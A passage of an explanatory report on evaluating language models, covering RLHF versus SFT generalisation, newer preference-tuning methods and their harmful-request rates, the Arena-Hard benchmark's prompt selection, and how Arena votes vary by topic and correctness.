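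A further set of experiments used Meta's OPT models in five sizes. The team split the Reddit data in two by post length, by sentiment, or by whether the post came from the relationships forum, and trained on one half. For SFT models, moving to other forums or to more positive posts made almost no difference, while moving from short posts to long ones lowered their scores. At the largest size, best-of-N sampling (here with 64 samples instead of 16) again ranked first, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both halves of each split. The reward model that scored the outputs was trained on the same pool of human comparisons as the reward models used for RLHF and best-of-64, so it may well have shared their mistakes, which would favour those two methods over SFT.

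In their abstract, Kirk and colleagues claim that RLHF generalises better than SFT to new inputs, particularly as they move further from the training data. They are more careful in their discussion. RLHF had the best win rates on unfamiliar instructions, but they wrote that "results are mixed" on measures that adjust for each model's performance on familiar prompts. RLHF generalised better on Sequential Instructions and "similarly or slightly worse than SFT" on easier shifts. The abstract's claim about larger shifts therefore rests mostly on one set of prompts, one pair of 7-billion-parameter models and one judge.

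There are reasons to expect such an advantage. RLHF trains a model on its own answers, whereas SFT uses only answers written by others. Research on other kinds of imitation learning has found that training a model on its own behavior can help it in unfamiliar situations. Kirk and colleagues also mention the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg's suggestion that SFT teaches a model to make statements that its own knowledge doesn't support. They tested neither explanation.

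RLHF models also wrote much less varied summaries of the same post than SFT models did. When the team drew 16 summaries of a post from each model, the largest OPT models scored 0.45 for differences in meaning with SFT and 0.06 with RLHF. Win rates don't measure this because judges see one answer at a time, but a writer who asks for several drafts to choose from will notice it.

### Why the generalisation gap is hard to read

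The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's win rates on familiar prompts and on AlpacaEval prompts. The two win rates are measured against different reference answers, which may differ in quality. If the AlpacaEval references are better, every model's win rate falls on those prompts, even if its own answers are as good as on the familiar ones.

Suppose an RLHF model wins 50% of comparisons with the references on familiar prompts and an SFT model wins 30%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the RLHF model should then beat the SFT model 70% of the time. Now suppose that on a new set of prompts both models do as well as before, but the references are 100 points stronger on Arena's scale.

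| Comparison | Familiar prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF model against references | 50% | 36% | 14 |
| SFT model against references | 30% | 19% | 11 |
| RLHF model against SFT model | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The RLHF model's gap is larger than the SFT model's only because its win rate started closer to 50%, where a given change in the opponent lowers the win rate by the most percentage points. Neither model has changed, so the larger gap doesn't mean that the RLHF model generalises worse.

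The same distortion appears even if the references stay equally good. Drops from 50% to 40% and from 90% to 80% both count as a gap of 10, but the first corresponds to 70 points on Arena's scale and the second to 141. Among models that usually lose to the references, equal gaps mean that the weaker model has lost more points on that scale. For example, if best-of-16 fell from 50% to 30% and SFT from 30% to 10%, they would lose 147 and 234 points, respectively. Best-of-16 and RLHF could therefore have an advantage that the similar gaps on news summaries don't show.

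This also makes the result on Sequential Instructions harder to dismiss. If the models there lost to text-davinci-003 more often than they won, better references would have widened the stronger model's gap the most. But the RLHF model, which was the stronger one, had the smaller gap.

Comparing two models directly avoids the problem with the references, because both models answer the same prompts and no third answer is involved. In the table, the direct win rate correctly stays at 70%, since the gap between the models hasn't changed. But a percentage point still means different amounts at different win rates. A rise of 3.5 points from 60% adds about 26 points on Arena's scale, while the same rise from 90% adds about 80. Like any win rate, a direct comparison also can't show whether both models have got worse.

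### Newer training methods on the same prompts

In a student workshop paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Janiak and colleagues tested more training methods on Kirk and colleagues' instructions. They trained the same AlpacaFarm SFT model further with PPO or one of three newer methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) is the closest to SFT. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes ORPO's objective as ordinary imitation of the preferred answer plus a term that raises that answer's odds relative to the rejected one.

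Janiak and colleagues didn't compute an overall win rate. Their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, decided on each criterion separately whether a model's answer was at least as good as the reference. For factuality, which they defined as accuracy and completeness, the model's answer won or tied this often when it wrote with little randomness:

| Method | Familiar prompts | AlpacaEval | Sequential Instructions |
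|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.1% | 62.0% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-16 | 78.7% | 64.0% | 79.5% |
| PPO | 76.2% | 58.9% | 74.5% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 63.4% | 82.7% |
| KTO | 78.3% | 65.8% | 83.9% |
| ORPO | 80.3% | 64.2% | 77.1% |

All six methods lost between 12 and 18 points on AlpacaEval. On Sequential Instructions, DPO and KTO improved and the other four lost little or nothing. The multi-step prompts were presumably harder for text-davinci-003 too, so the models did no worse relative to it.

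DPO and KTO led SFT by about 2 points on familiar prompts and by 7 and 8 points on Sequential Instructions, which fits Kirk and colleagues' main finding. The result for PPO, the method Kirk and colleagues used, doesn't fit. PPO was level with SFT on familiar prompts and slightly behind it on both other sets. The ranking of the methods didn't carry over, as ORPO fell from first on familiar prompts, where the differences were small, to fourth on Sequential Instructions.

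The PPO result is uncertain, because another table in the same paper implies a factuality rate of 84.2% for PPO on Sequential Instructions, not 74.5%. PPO's answers are also far less concise in that table. Janiak and colleagues mention that AlpacaFarm's original PPO model tended to be long-winded and theirs did not, so that table's figures may come from the original model, which Kirk and colleagues tested. If so, the two studies agree, and the advantage of PPO on these prompts depends on the training data, to which Janiak and colleagues had added comparisons about safety.

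Repeating the tests with Alibaba's Qwen2 as the starting model gave a different pattern. The SFT model's factuality rate was 32 points higher on Sequential Instructions than on familiar prompts, while the rates of DPO, KTO and ORPO rose by at most 7 points. Measured by the generalisation gap, SFT generalised best by a wide margin. However, the gap is only the difference between the two rates, so SFT may simply have had a very low rate on familiar prompts.

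Scoring each criterion separately also shows how the choice of evaluator could change the winner. On Sequential Instructions, DPO matched or beat the reference more often than SFT on factuality (83% against 76%) but much less often on conciseness (31% against 57%). An evaluator who wants a complete answer would probably choose DPO, but one who wants a short answer might choose SFT. The conciseness figures are rough, because the judge agreed with human annotators only 63% of the time on conciseness, when guessing would give about 50%, compared with 78% on factuality. Both agreement rates come from answers by four other models, not the ones compared here.

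The methods differed far more on harmful requests. Janiak and colleagues measured how often each model answered requests it should have refused, on a familiar set and on two others, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

| Method | Familiar harmful requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17% | 58% | 91% |
| Best-of-16 | 13% | 54% | 88% |
| ORPO | 7% | 39% | 50% |
| PPO | 6% | 18% | 0.4% |
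| KTO | 5% | 31% | 37% |
| DPO | 2% | 13% | 3% |

On familiar requests, KTO looked slightly safer than PPO, but on DataAdvisor it answered 37% of harmful requests while PPO answered almost none. A developer choosing between them based on the familiar requests would have picked KTO, which did much worse on DataAdvisor. The comparison with SFT is less fair because the SFT model had never trained on the safety data that all the other methods used, so its failure can't be attributed to supervised fine-tuning itself.

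The best-of-16 results support Kirk and colleagues' explanation of the method's limits. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but still answered 88% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests, probably because the SFT model's 16 attempts rarely included a refusal. When Janiak and colleagues sampled from the SFT model more randomly, the rate fell to 74%, presumably because the attempts included a refusal more often.

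### The same order at very different win rates

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) reports win rates for two methods, RE-Control and the paper's own Pref-CTRL, that changed greatly between datasets, though the methods ranked in the same order. Both methods leave the language model's weights unchanged. They train a small additional network to predict how good an answer will be, and use its predictions to adjust the model's internal activations as it writes. Pref-CTRL's network also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

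Ashrafi and colleagues trained these networks on one dataset and tested them on others without retraining. The training dataset was either SHP, which contains Reddit answers, or HH-RLHF, which contains Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. The test prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers 19 categories of harm, and Nectar, which contains prompts with ranked answers from various language models. Two model judges compared each output with the answer that the test dataset marked as preferred.

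| Trained on | Tested on | Judge | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | Llama | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | DeepSeek | 33.7% | 35.7% |

With the Llama judge, Pref-CTRL trained on HH-RLHF won 80% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 32% on Nectar, neither of which it was trained on. On new prompts from HH-RLHF, it won between 83% and 86%, depending on the underlying model. Its win rate was therefore a few points lower on PKU-SafeRLHF and about 50 points lower on Nectar, and the HH-RLHF result alone would not have predicted either figure. Much of the difference between the two datasets probably comes from the answers Pref-CTRL was compared against, since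 Nectar's preferred answers are those ranked best among several language models' attempts.

Pref-CTRL scored 1.7 to 2 points higher than RE-Control in all six rows. This is some evidence that the order carries over, but weaker evidence than six separate wins, because the two judges evaluated the same answers. With 1,000 prompts per test, sampling error alone could produce a difference of 3 or 4 points if the two methods' results were independent. Comparing answers to the same prompts reduces that error, but Ashrafi and colleagues report no significance tests for these datasets.

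Their tests on familiar data also include DPO, and the ranking of the methods was less stable there. On SHP prompts with Vicuna-7B as the underlying model, Pref-CTRL led DPO by 73.5% to 71.8% with the Llama judge. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge and the same prompts and reference answers, DPO led by 56.3% to 53.7%.

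## Choosing hard prompts: Arena-Hard and its WildChat counterpart

Ranking a new model on Arena takes thousands of votes, so developers often use a few hundred fixed prompts and a model judge instead. This is useful only if the ranking agrees with that of Arena's voters, which depends heavily on the prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe BenchBuilder, a program that automatically picks prompts for this purpose, and Arena-Hard, the 500-prompt benchmark they made with it. Several of them had also helped build Arena.

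### From 200,000 prompts to 500

BenchBuilder started with 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Arena. It removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and anything not in English. An OpenAI model then converted each remaining prompt into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar embeddings into about 4,000 topics.

Next, GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt from 0 to 7, with one point for each quality it found. The qualities were specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. In examples that Arena's team published, "hello" scores 0, "what is cake" scores 1, and a request for the exact recipe of a nutrient solution for growing lettuce scores 6.

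BenchBuilder discarded every prompt that scored below 6 and every topic with an average score below 5. From the more than 500 topics left, it chose 250 at random and took two prompts from each.

Arena-Hard is deliberately unrepresentative of what people ask on Arena. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, only 17.9% scored 6 or more, and 0.2% had all seven qualities. Nearly every prompt in Arena-Hard must therefore lack exactly one quality. The missing quality is probably creativity in most cases, since it was the rarest of the seven (26.1% of sampled prompts had it). Taking two prompts per topic also gives a niche subject as much weight as a very popular one.

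### What easy prompts hide

To test whether the score mattered, Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three pairs of models: GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and Mistral Large and Mixtral. In all three pairs, the stronger model's win rate rose with the prompts' scores. Each win rate combines two scores, or about 100 prompts, and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the trend across the pairs is better evidence than any single win rate.

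A win rate near 50% on easy prompts may therefore result from the prompts rather than from the models being equally good. Win rates on hard prompts, by contrast, overstate how often typical users will notice an improvement. Suppose a model wins 80% of comparisons on the 18% of Arena prompts that score 6 or more, and ties with its opponent on the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.18 × 80% + 0.82 × 50%, or about 55%.

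Human votes also change with prompt difficulty. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) applied the same seven criteria to more than a million Arena prompts and recalculated the leaderboard using only votes on prompts that scored at least 6. On all English prompts, Meta's small Llama-3-8B was about level with GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, so voters comparing the two would have chosen it about half the time. On hard English prompts, it dropped well down the ranking.

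On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B scored only 20.6% against the same version of GPT-4. The fall from about 50% reflects changes in the judge and the scoring as well as the prompts. A model judge replaced the voters, and a heavy defeat lowers the score more than a narrow one. Still, a developer who expected the Arena-Hard win rate to match the share of Arena visitors who prefer the model would have been wrong by about 30 points.

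### Measuring the match with Arena

Arena-Hard compares every model with a fixed opponent, originally GPT-4-0314, and the choice of opponent can affect the ranking. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo by default, writes its own answer to the prompt and then rates the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It rates each pair in both orders, giving 1,000 judgements per model. Li and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these judgements, converted them to win rates against GPT-4-0314, and resampled the data 100 times to obtain 95% intervals.

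They wanted a benchmark that could tell models apart and that put them in the same order as Arena's voters. They measured the first property with

separability = share of model pairs whose 95% intervals do not overlap

and the second with

agreement with confidence = (pairs ordered as on Arena − pairs ordered the other way) / pairs that Arena separates

Only pairs that both the benchmark and Arena separate count in the numerator. A benchmark gains nothing from a pair it cannot separate and loses a point for each pair it confidently puts in the wrong order. The denominator follows *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post in which LMSYS, Arena's original research group, introduced Arena-Hard. Dividing by all pairs, as the later paper's wording implies, would cap agreement at Arena's own separability of 85.8%, but the paper reports 90.9%.

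The main test used 20 models and Arena's ranking from votes on English prompts in April 2024. AlpacaEval 2.0 here includes its correction for answer length. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Spearman's rank correlation is 100% when two rankings are identical and about 0% when they are unrelated.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
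| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with Arena | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |

The rank correlations are similar, but MT-Bench scores far lower on the other two measures. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and MT-Bench separated only 43 of them. Ordering all 43 correctly would give an agreement of only about 26%, which is what it scored. MT-Bench hardly ever contradicted Arena's voters, but it was too imprecise to show which model was better in most pairs.

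The paper's abstract gives a higher correlation with human rankings, 98.6%, from a different comparison. For that figure, Li and colleagues used votes on Arena's hard English prompts instead of all English prompts, and adjusted both rankings for style (the length and formatting of answers).

| Arena votes used for comparison | Adjusted for style | Rank correlation with Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | Neither ranking | 93.2% |
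| Hard English prompts | Neither ranking | 96.7% |
| Hard English prompts | Both rankings | 98.6% |

Arena-Hard matched the voters better when the voters' prompts were more like its own. The 93.2% is the relevant figure for predicting votes on Arena's usual mix of English prompts. It is higher partly because the models' Arena-Hard scores range from under 10% to over 80%, which makes them easier to rank than close competitors.

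### Hard and random prompts from WildChat

Li and colleagues then ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. About 4,500 prompts (3%) in 185 topics passed the filter. They took two prompts from each of the 125 best topics to make a new benchmark, Wild-Hard. For comparison, they also drew 250 prompts from WildChat at random.

They also tested random prompts from Arena and a set selected by Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-4-Turbo. The published percentages are consistent with ten models per test, though the ten may differ between the two sources.

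| Prompts | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, selected (Wild-Hard) | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| WildChat, random | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| Arena, selected by GPT-4-Turbo (Arena-Hard) | 88.9% | 88.4% | 96.4% |
| Arena, selected by Llama-3-70B | 84.4% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Arena, random, first set | 68.9% | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| Arena, random, second set | 64.4% | 58.1% | 70.9% |

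Selected WildChat prompts reproduced Arena's ranking almost as well as Arena's own prompts did, while random WildChat prompts reproduced it poorly. Noise is probably not the main reason, even though 250 easy prompts give little information about which model is better. Noise should mostly keep the prompts from separating models, but the random prompts still separated three quarters of the pairs.

Ten models form 45 pairs, and the percentages imply that Arena separated 44 of them. On Wild-Hard, 39 of these pairs came out in Arena's order and none were confidently reversed. On the random prompts, 25 came out in Arena's order and 9 were confidently reversed. Sampling error is a poor explanation for nine reversals, because it would separate the 95% intervals of two equally good models less than 1% of the time. But a single model could account for all nine, since moving it from last place to first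 would reverse nine pairs and produce a correlation of 45.5%.

The models may rank differently on what ChatGPT users ask. The votes on Llama-3-8B show that changing the prompts can have this effect with human judges. But this can't be the whole explanation, because random prompts from Arena also gave a ranking quite different from Arena's. They come from the same source as the prompts that visitors voted on, so they should have matched Arena's ranking best if only the prompt mix mattered. They reached 71–73% on ten models, and 65–73% when Li and colleagues tested 20. Arena-Hard, which leaves out most of what visitors ask, did much better.

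The judge is the most likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo and a human voter have the same reason to reject a wrong answer to a technical question, but when both answers to a casual question are acceptable, the choice depends on taste, and the judge's taste may differ from the voters'. If this is right, BenchBuilder's filter selects the prompts on which a model judge is a good substitute for Arena's voters. The choice of judge still matters on those prompts. Arena-Hard's rank correlation with Arena fell to 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and 70.5% with Llama-3-70B, about as low as GPT-4-Turbo's on random Arena prompts.

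The difference between the two sources probably explains some of the WildChat result. Random Arena prompts confidently reversed at most three pairs, while random WildChat prompts reversed nine. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there was only one random WildChat set and the models may have differed.

Li and colleagues' comparison also does not show how much of the improvement comes from difficulty. BenchBuilder selects hard prompts and spreads them evenly over topics, while the random sets were neither selected for difficulty nor balanced by topic. A random set with the same spread of topics would have shown how much each step contributes.

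### The circularity objection

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena, and Li and colleagues validated it against Arena's votes. The two rankings could therefore match closely only because they share prompts, and Arena-Hard's ranking might not hold elsewhere. Another concern is that GPT-4-Turbo both selected the prompts and judged the answers. LMSYS acknowledged that using language models to choose the prompts could have biased the selection.

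The Wild-Hard results address part of this objection. Wild-Hard ranked the models in nearly the same order without using any prompts from Arena, so the match doesn't depend on shared prompts. Nor does it depend on the judge having picked its own questions, since the set chosen by Llama-3-70B did as well as the one chosen by GPT-4-Turbo.

But the WildChat benchmark was still compared with Arena's ranking. The filter selected for the same seven qualities in both sources, so it probably found similar prompts, mostly well-defined technical problems. The result shows that a ranking carries over from one collection of hard prompts to another, and from there to Arena's voters. It doesn't show that Arena's ranking holds for WildChat's users, because nobody asked those users, or any other people, to compare the answers. If their preferences on ordinary prompts resemble GPT-4-Turbo's, the 45.5% means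 that Arena's ranking would serve them badly, but the ranking might still suit them if GPT-4-Turbo misjudges such prompts. Human votes on the 250 random prompts would help to show which is true.

Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, compiled 1,573 prompts from open datasets, covering law, medicine, finance, mathematics, coding and several languages besides English. They balanced the categories but did not filter for difficulty. With GPT-4o as the judge, their set had 84.4% agreement with Arena on ten models, versus 75.5% for Arena-Hard and 64.4% for AlpacaEval.

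The lead over Arena-Hard is 4 pairs out of 45, and Raju and colleagues had also told their judge to put correctness before style. Still, a balanced set of ordinary domain questions did at least as well as the hard ones, which supports the idea that an even spread of topics accounts for some of BenchBuilder's success. Raju and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, used Arena to measure human preference.

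### Arena-Hard v2.0 and random prompts in 2026

Arena-Hard v2.0, the current version, has a narrower range of prompts. Its main set contains 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts, according to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), whereas general chat made up about 30% of the original. OpenAI's o3-mini has replaced GPT-4-0314 as the opponent, and the official judge is Google's Gemini 2.5, with an adjustment for style. The 2024 correlations were measured with different prompts, models and judges, so they are weak evidence of how well v2.0 matches the preferences of today's voters.

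Neighbouring models on v2.0 also score so close together that chance can reorder them. Yorke ran the benchmark on GPT-4.1 mini three times, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and the same answers, prompts and settings each time. The model's overall score moved by only about a point, but its rank among 28 models went from 11th to 7th and back to 11th.

Rankings from random prompts still match Arena's less closely, even with newer judges. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) had several recent models judge answers from 20 of the models with the most Arena votes to 100 random English Arena prompts. The rank correlations with human votes were between 0.67 and 0.78, with very wide intervals (0.29 to 0.92 for one judge). They attribute the low values to the models being stronger and closer in strength than those of 2024. That is surely part of the reason, but the lack of a filter may also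 matter, since the values are close to the 65–73% that GPT-4-Turbo reached on random Arena prompts in 2024.

### Expert prompts

The share of hard prompts on Arena rose from about 20% in May 2024 to about a third by November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* describes a rise since the site opened in 2023, with more hard prompts during the school year, perhaps because of homework. In May 2026 Arena also began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats, which it converts into comparisons. These chats contain more long, hard and coding-related requests. The overall leaderboard therefore measures preferences on a harder mix of prompts than it used to, though its name and scale are the same.

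The hard category had become less selective, with a third of all prompts counted as hard. In November 2025 Arena added an Expert leaderboard for the 5.5% of prompts with the deepest reasoning and greatest specificity. Its scores come from human votes, so, unlike Arena-Hard, it can show how rankings change with difficulty without relying on a model judge.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and expert scores for 139 models in December 2025, after adjusting for style. The two models below scored nearly the same on general prompts.

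| | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 1465 | 1440 |
| Implied win rate of Opus against Grok | 49% | 65% |

Models that reason at length before answering had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others had a median loss of 9. But the type of model predicted individual results poorly. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and 52 with it.

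Arena identifies expert prompts from their text and doesn't check who wrote them. But the people who ask specialist questions also vote on the answers, and they presumably know more about the subject than the average visitor. The 16-point difference in Opus's win rate could therefore come from harder prompts, better-informed voters, or both.

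## Arena votes split by topic

Arena's hard and expert leaderboards sort prompts by difficulty. Researchers have also sorted prompts by subject to see whether voters prefer the same models for algebra, spreadsheets or travel plans as they do overall.

### How the site collects votes

Arena's visitors choose the prompt, and the site chooses two anonymous models to answer it. A visitor who can't decide from the first pair of answers can continue the conversation with both models before voting. In the January 2024 data, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes concern a single pair of answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* lists anonymity as one of the site's strengths, because voters cannot judge a model by its reputation. An answer sometimes reveals the model's name, so Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that contained the names of models or companies. Visitors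 can also pick two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of its public rankings.

Arena does not always draw its pairs of models evenly. In 2024 it favoured pairs of similar strength, because telling which of two close models is better takes more votes. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. For example, under the April 2026 version, Arena might show new and leading models more often. Arena reweights votes to correct its scores for this unevenness, but a plain win rate is uncorrected.

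Arena lists a model once its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. That may be enough for an overall score, but if those votes were spread evenly over 50 subjects, each subject would have 20.

### What visitors asked

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. To sort the prompts, they had a small OpenAI model describe each one's topic in a sentence, then grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters. A larger model arranged the clusters into 53 categories under eight headings, and the researchers corrected the result by hand.

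About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. Jung and colleagues infer that developers and people who work on AI are overrepresented among the voters. A company whose customers never write code would therefore be relying on an overall ranking in which nearly a third of the votes are about programming.

More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters chose a winner in 79% of these comparisons, versus 72.5% of all comparisons, even though the answers to greetings were often nearly the same. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary. Some may reflect a real preference for a warmer or shorter reply, but a buyer would learn little from that about how the model handles work.

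Another 205 prompts were versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a popular test of whether a model can count letters. A vote on any of these prompts counts as much as a vote on any other, even though they all repeat one question.

Jung and colleagues warn that such prompts can distort rankings, but the effect on the overall ranking must be small. Greetings make up less than 1% of the data. If voters had voted at random on every greeting, a model that won 60% of its other comparisons would still win 59.9% overall. The distortion could be much larger in a category of short, simple questions, where greetings and letter-counting make up a larger share of the votes.

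### Where the order carries over

A model's win rate can vary widely by topic. In an early test by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python and on 53% of prompts about films. They used 30 prompts per topic and a model judge, so the figures are rough, but the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain.

Jung and colleagues used human votes and many more models. They calculated each model's win rate in each of the 53 categories, leaving out ties, and compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking.

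| Category | Rank correlation with the overall list |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend (the visible part of websites) | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

The table shows the three highest and the three lowest correlations, so the correlation was at least 0.76 in 51 of the 53 categories. Models that do well overall tend to do well on most subjects. This helps in ruling out weak models but is less useful for choosing among the best, because with a correlation of 0.76 the top models could still rank quite differently within a category.

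The order changed most in data processing. None of the eight Anthropic Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for this category. Someone choosing a model to clean up tables of figures would have missed all three by looking only at the overall top 20.

To find out why, Jung and colleagues gave a language model the winning and losing answers and asked it to explain the result. According to its explanation, Claude won because it handled structured data correctly and precisely. This is weak evidence, since the model was told which answer had won and would probably have produced a plausible reason for either outcome. But the result fits LMArena's later finding that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on expert prompts than on general ones.

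The largest change in rank was in mathematics, where minimax-m1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, placed first, compared with 19th overall. It won 138 mathematics comparisons and lost 30, a win rate of 82%. On algebra problems, its win rate was 95%.

### Small cells and uneven opponents

Dividing the votes into 53 categories leaves few for each model. An average category has about 2,560 votes, of which about 1,860 have a winner. Each vote compares two of the 53 models, so a typical model has about 70 decisive votes per category, and its win rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Many models' win rates differ by less than that. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, more than the average category has.

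With so much noise, some categories would disagree with the overall list even if no model were better at one subject than another. Chance could explain much of why the correlation for simple queries is only 0.76. The correlations above 0.93 look surprisingly high, especially for narrow subjects such as home maintenance. Jung and colleagues adjusted win rates from small samples with Bayesian smoothing, which pulls them towards an expected value. If that value was the model's own overall win rate, small categories would match the overall list almost automatically.

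Jung and colleagues also repeated the sorting with different numbers of clusters, and 86% of the prompts they compared kept the same classification, high or low disagreement. The pattern therefore doesn't depend much on how they drew the categories. But they used the same votes each time, so the check is a weak test for sampling error.

Minimax-m1's win rate in mathematics differed from its win rate elsewhere by more than eight standard errors, which is too large to be chance. Among the 2,809 combinations of 53 models and 53 categories, chance alone would produce a largest difference of about 3.6 standard errors. The result for data processing is less certain, because Jung and colleagues singled it out for having the lowest correlation, and the lowest correlation is likely to be low partly by chance.

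The analysis also used raw win rates, which are misleading because they depend on the opponents each model happened to face. Suppose model A scores 1100 and usually faces opponents that also score 1100, while model B scores 1050 and usually faces opponents that score 1000. A wins 50% of its comparisons and B wins 57%, so B ranks higher by win rate, even though A would beat B 57% of the time.

This could easily shuffle models that are close together, but it probably doesn't explain the main findings. Moondra and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores, which take the opponents into account, to the same release of Arena data. Their overall top 15 also leaves out minimax-m1 and every Claude model, so the low overall positions are real. Differences in opponents probably don't explain the jump in mathematics either. Arena's policy does not tie the choice of models to the subject of the prompt,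 so the opponents that minimax-m1 met on mathematics should have been about as strong as those it met elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the Claude models, but their exact places in the top five could change because Jung and colleagues did not calculate adjusted scores within categories.

### Whether voters choose the right answer

Jung and colleagues examined how closely Arena votes on mathematics prompts follow correctness. From 8,035 prompts that Arena had tagged as mathematical, GPT-5.2 selected the 2,773 with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then graded both models' responses to each prompt. The analysis covers the 2,143 pairs on which the two graders agreed.

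| The two answers | Share of pairs | How people voted |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67% | Chose a winner 56% of the time |
| One right, one wrong | 23% | Chose the right answer 74% of the time |
| Both wrong | about 10% | Not reported |

The remaining 26% of votes include both ties and votes for a wrong answer, and the paper doesn't give the split. In both cases, the model that was better at math answered correctly but didn't win the vote. The researchers read examples of the mistaken votes and found complex formulas and calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

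The first row affects the ranking more than the second. Out of every 100 pairs, voters picked a winner between two right answers about 38 times and picked the only right answer about 17 times. Most of the votes that separate good models in mathematics are therefore about something other than the result. These votes can still be useful, since a student may well learn more from one correct solution than from another, but a test with an answer key would be better for a buyer who needs correct answers. Voters ranked minimax-m1 first and the graders' verdicts put it fourth for accuracy, so the votes overstate its position only slightly.

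Jung and colleagues suggest that voters choose between two right answers by their style of explanation. They had GPT-5.2 tag each answer for six traits, such as conciseness and clear structure. When voters chose between two right answers, the answers' tags overlapped by 0.3 on average (1 would mean identical tags), compared with 0.5 for answers paired at random. The tagging alone could have produced this difference, because GPT-5.2 tagged the two answers to each prompt by comparing them, which draws attention to contrasts, whereas the randomly paired answers were tagged in separate comparisons. The winners' traits also don't show that voters favour one style, since 50% were concise and 48% were elaborate.

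Both graders are language models, and if they made the same mistake, a voter who was right would count as wrong, which would lower the 74% figure. Leaving out the 630 pairs on which the graders disagreed probably raised it. Those were presumably the harder or more ambiguous problems, on which voters would also have done worse, so 74% may be too high for mathematics as a whole.

### Prompts that voters cannot check

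Voters can judge answers to math questions fairly easily when there is a definite answer. Anyone can check a discount with a calculator, and some visitors already know the answer to the question they ask. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or a point of tax law usually doesn't know the answer, so they can judge whether a response is clear, relevant and confident, but not whether it is true. The correct answer probably gets less than 74% of the votes on such prompts.

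Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of Arena comparisons again, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts with a search engine.

| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against | Arena voters | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Fact-checking the answers raised the stronger model's win rate by 6 to 13 points. The experts agreed with the voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that difference to voters overlooking factual errors.

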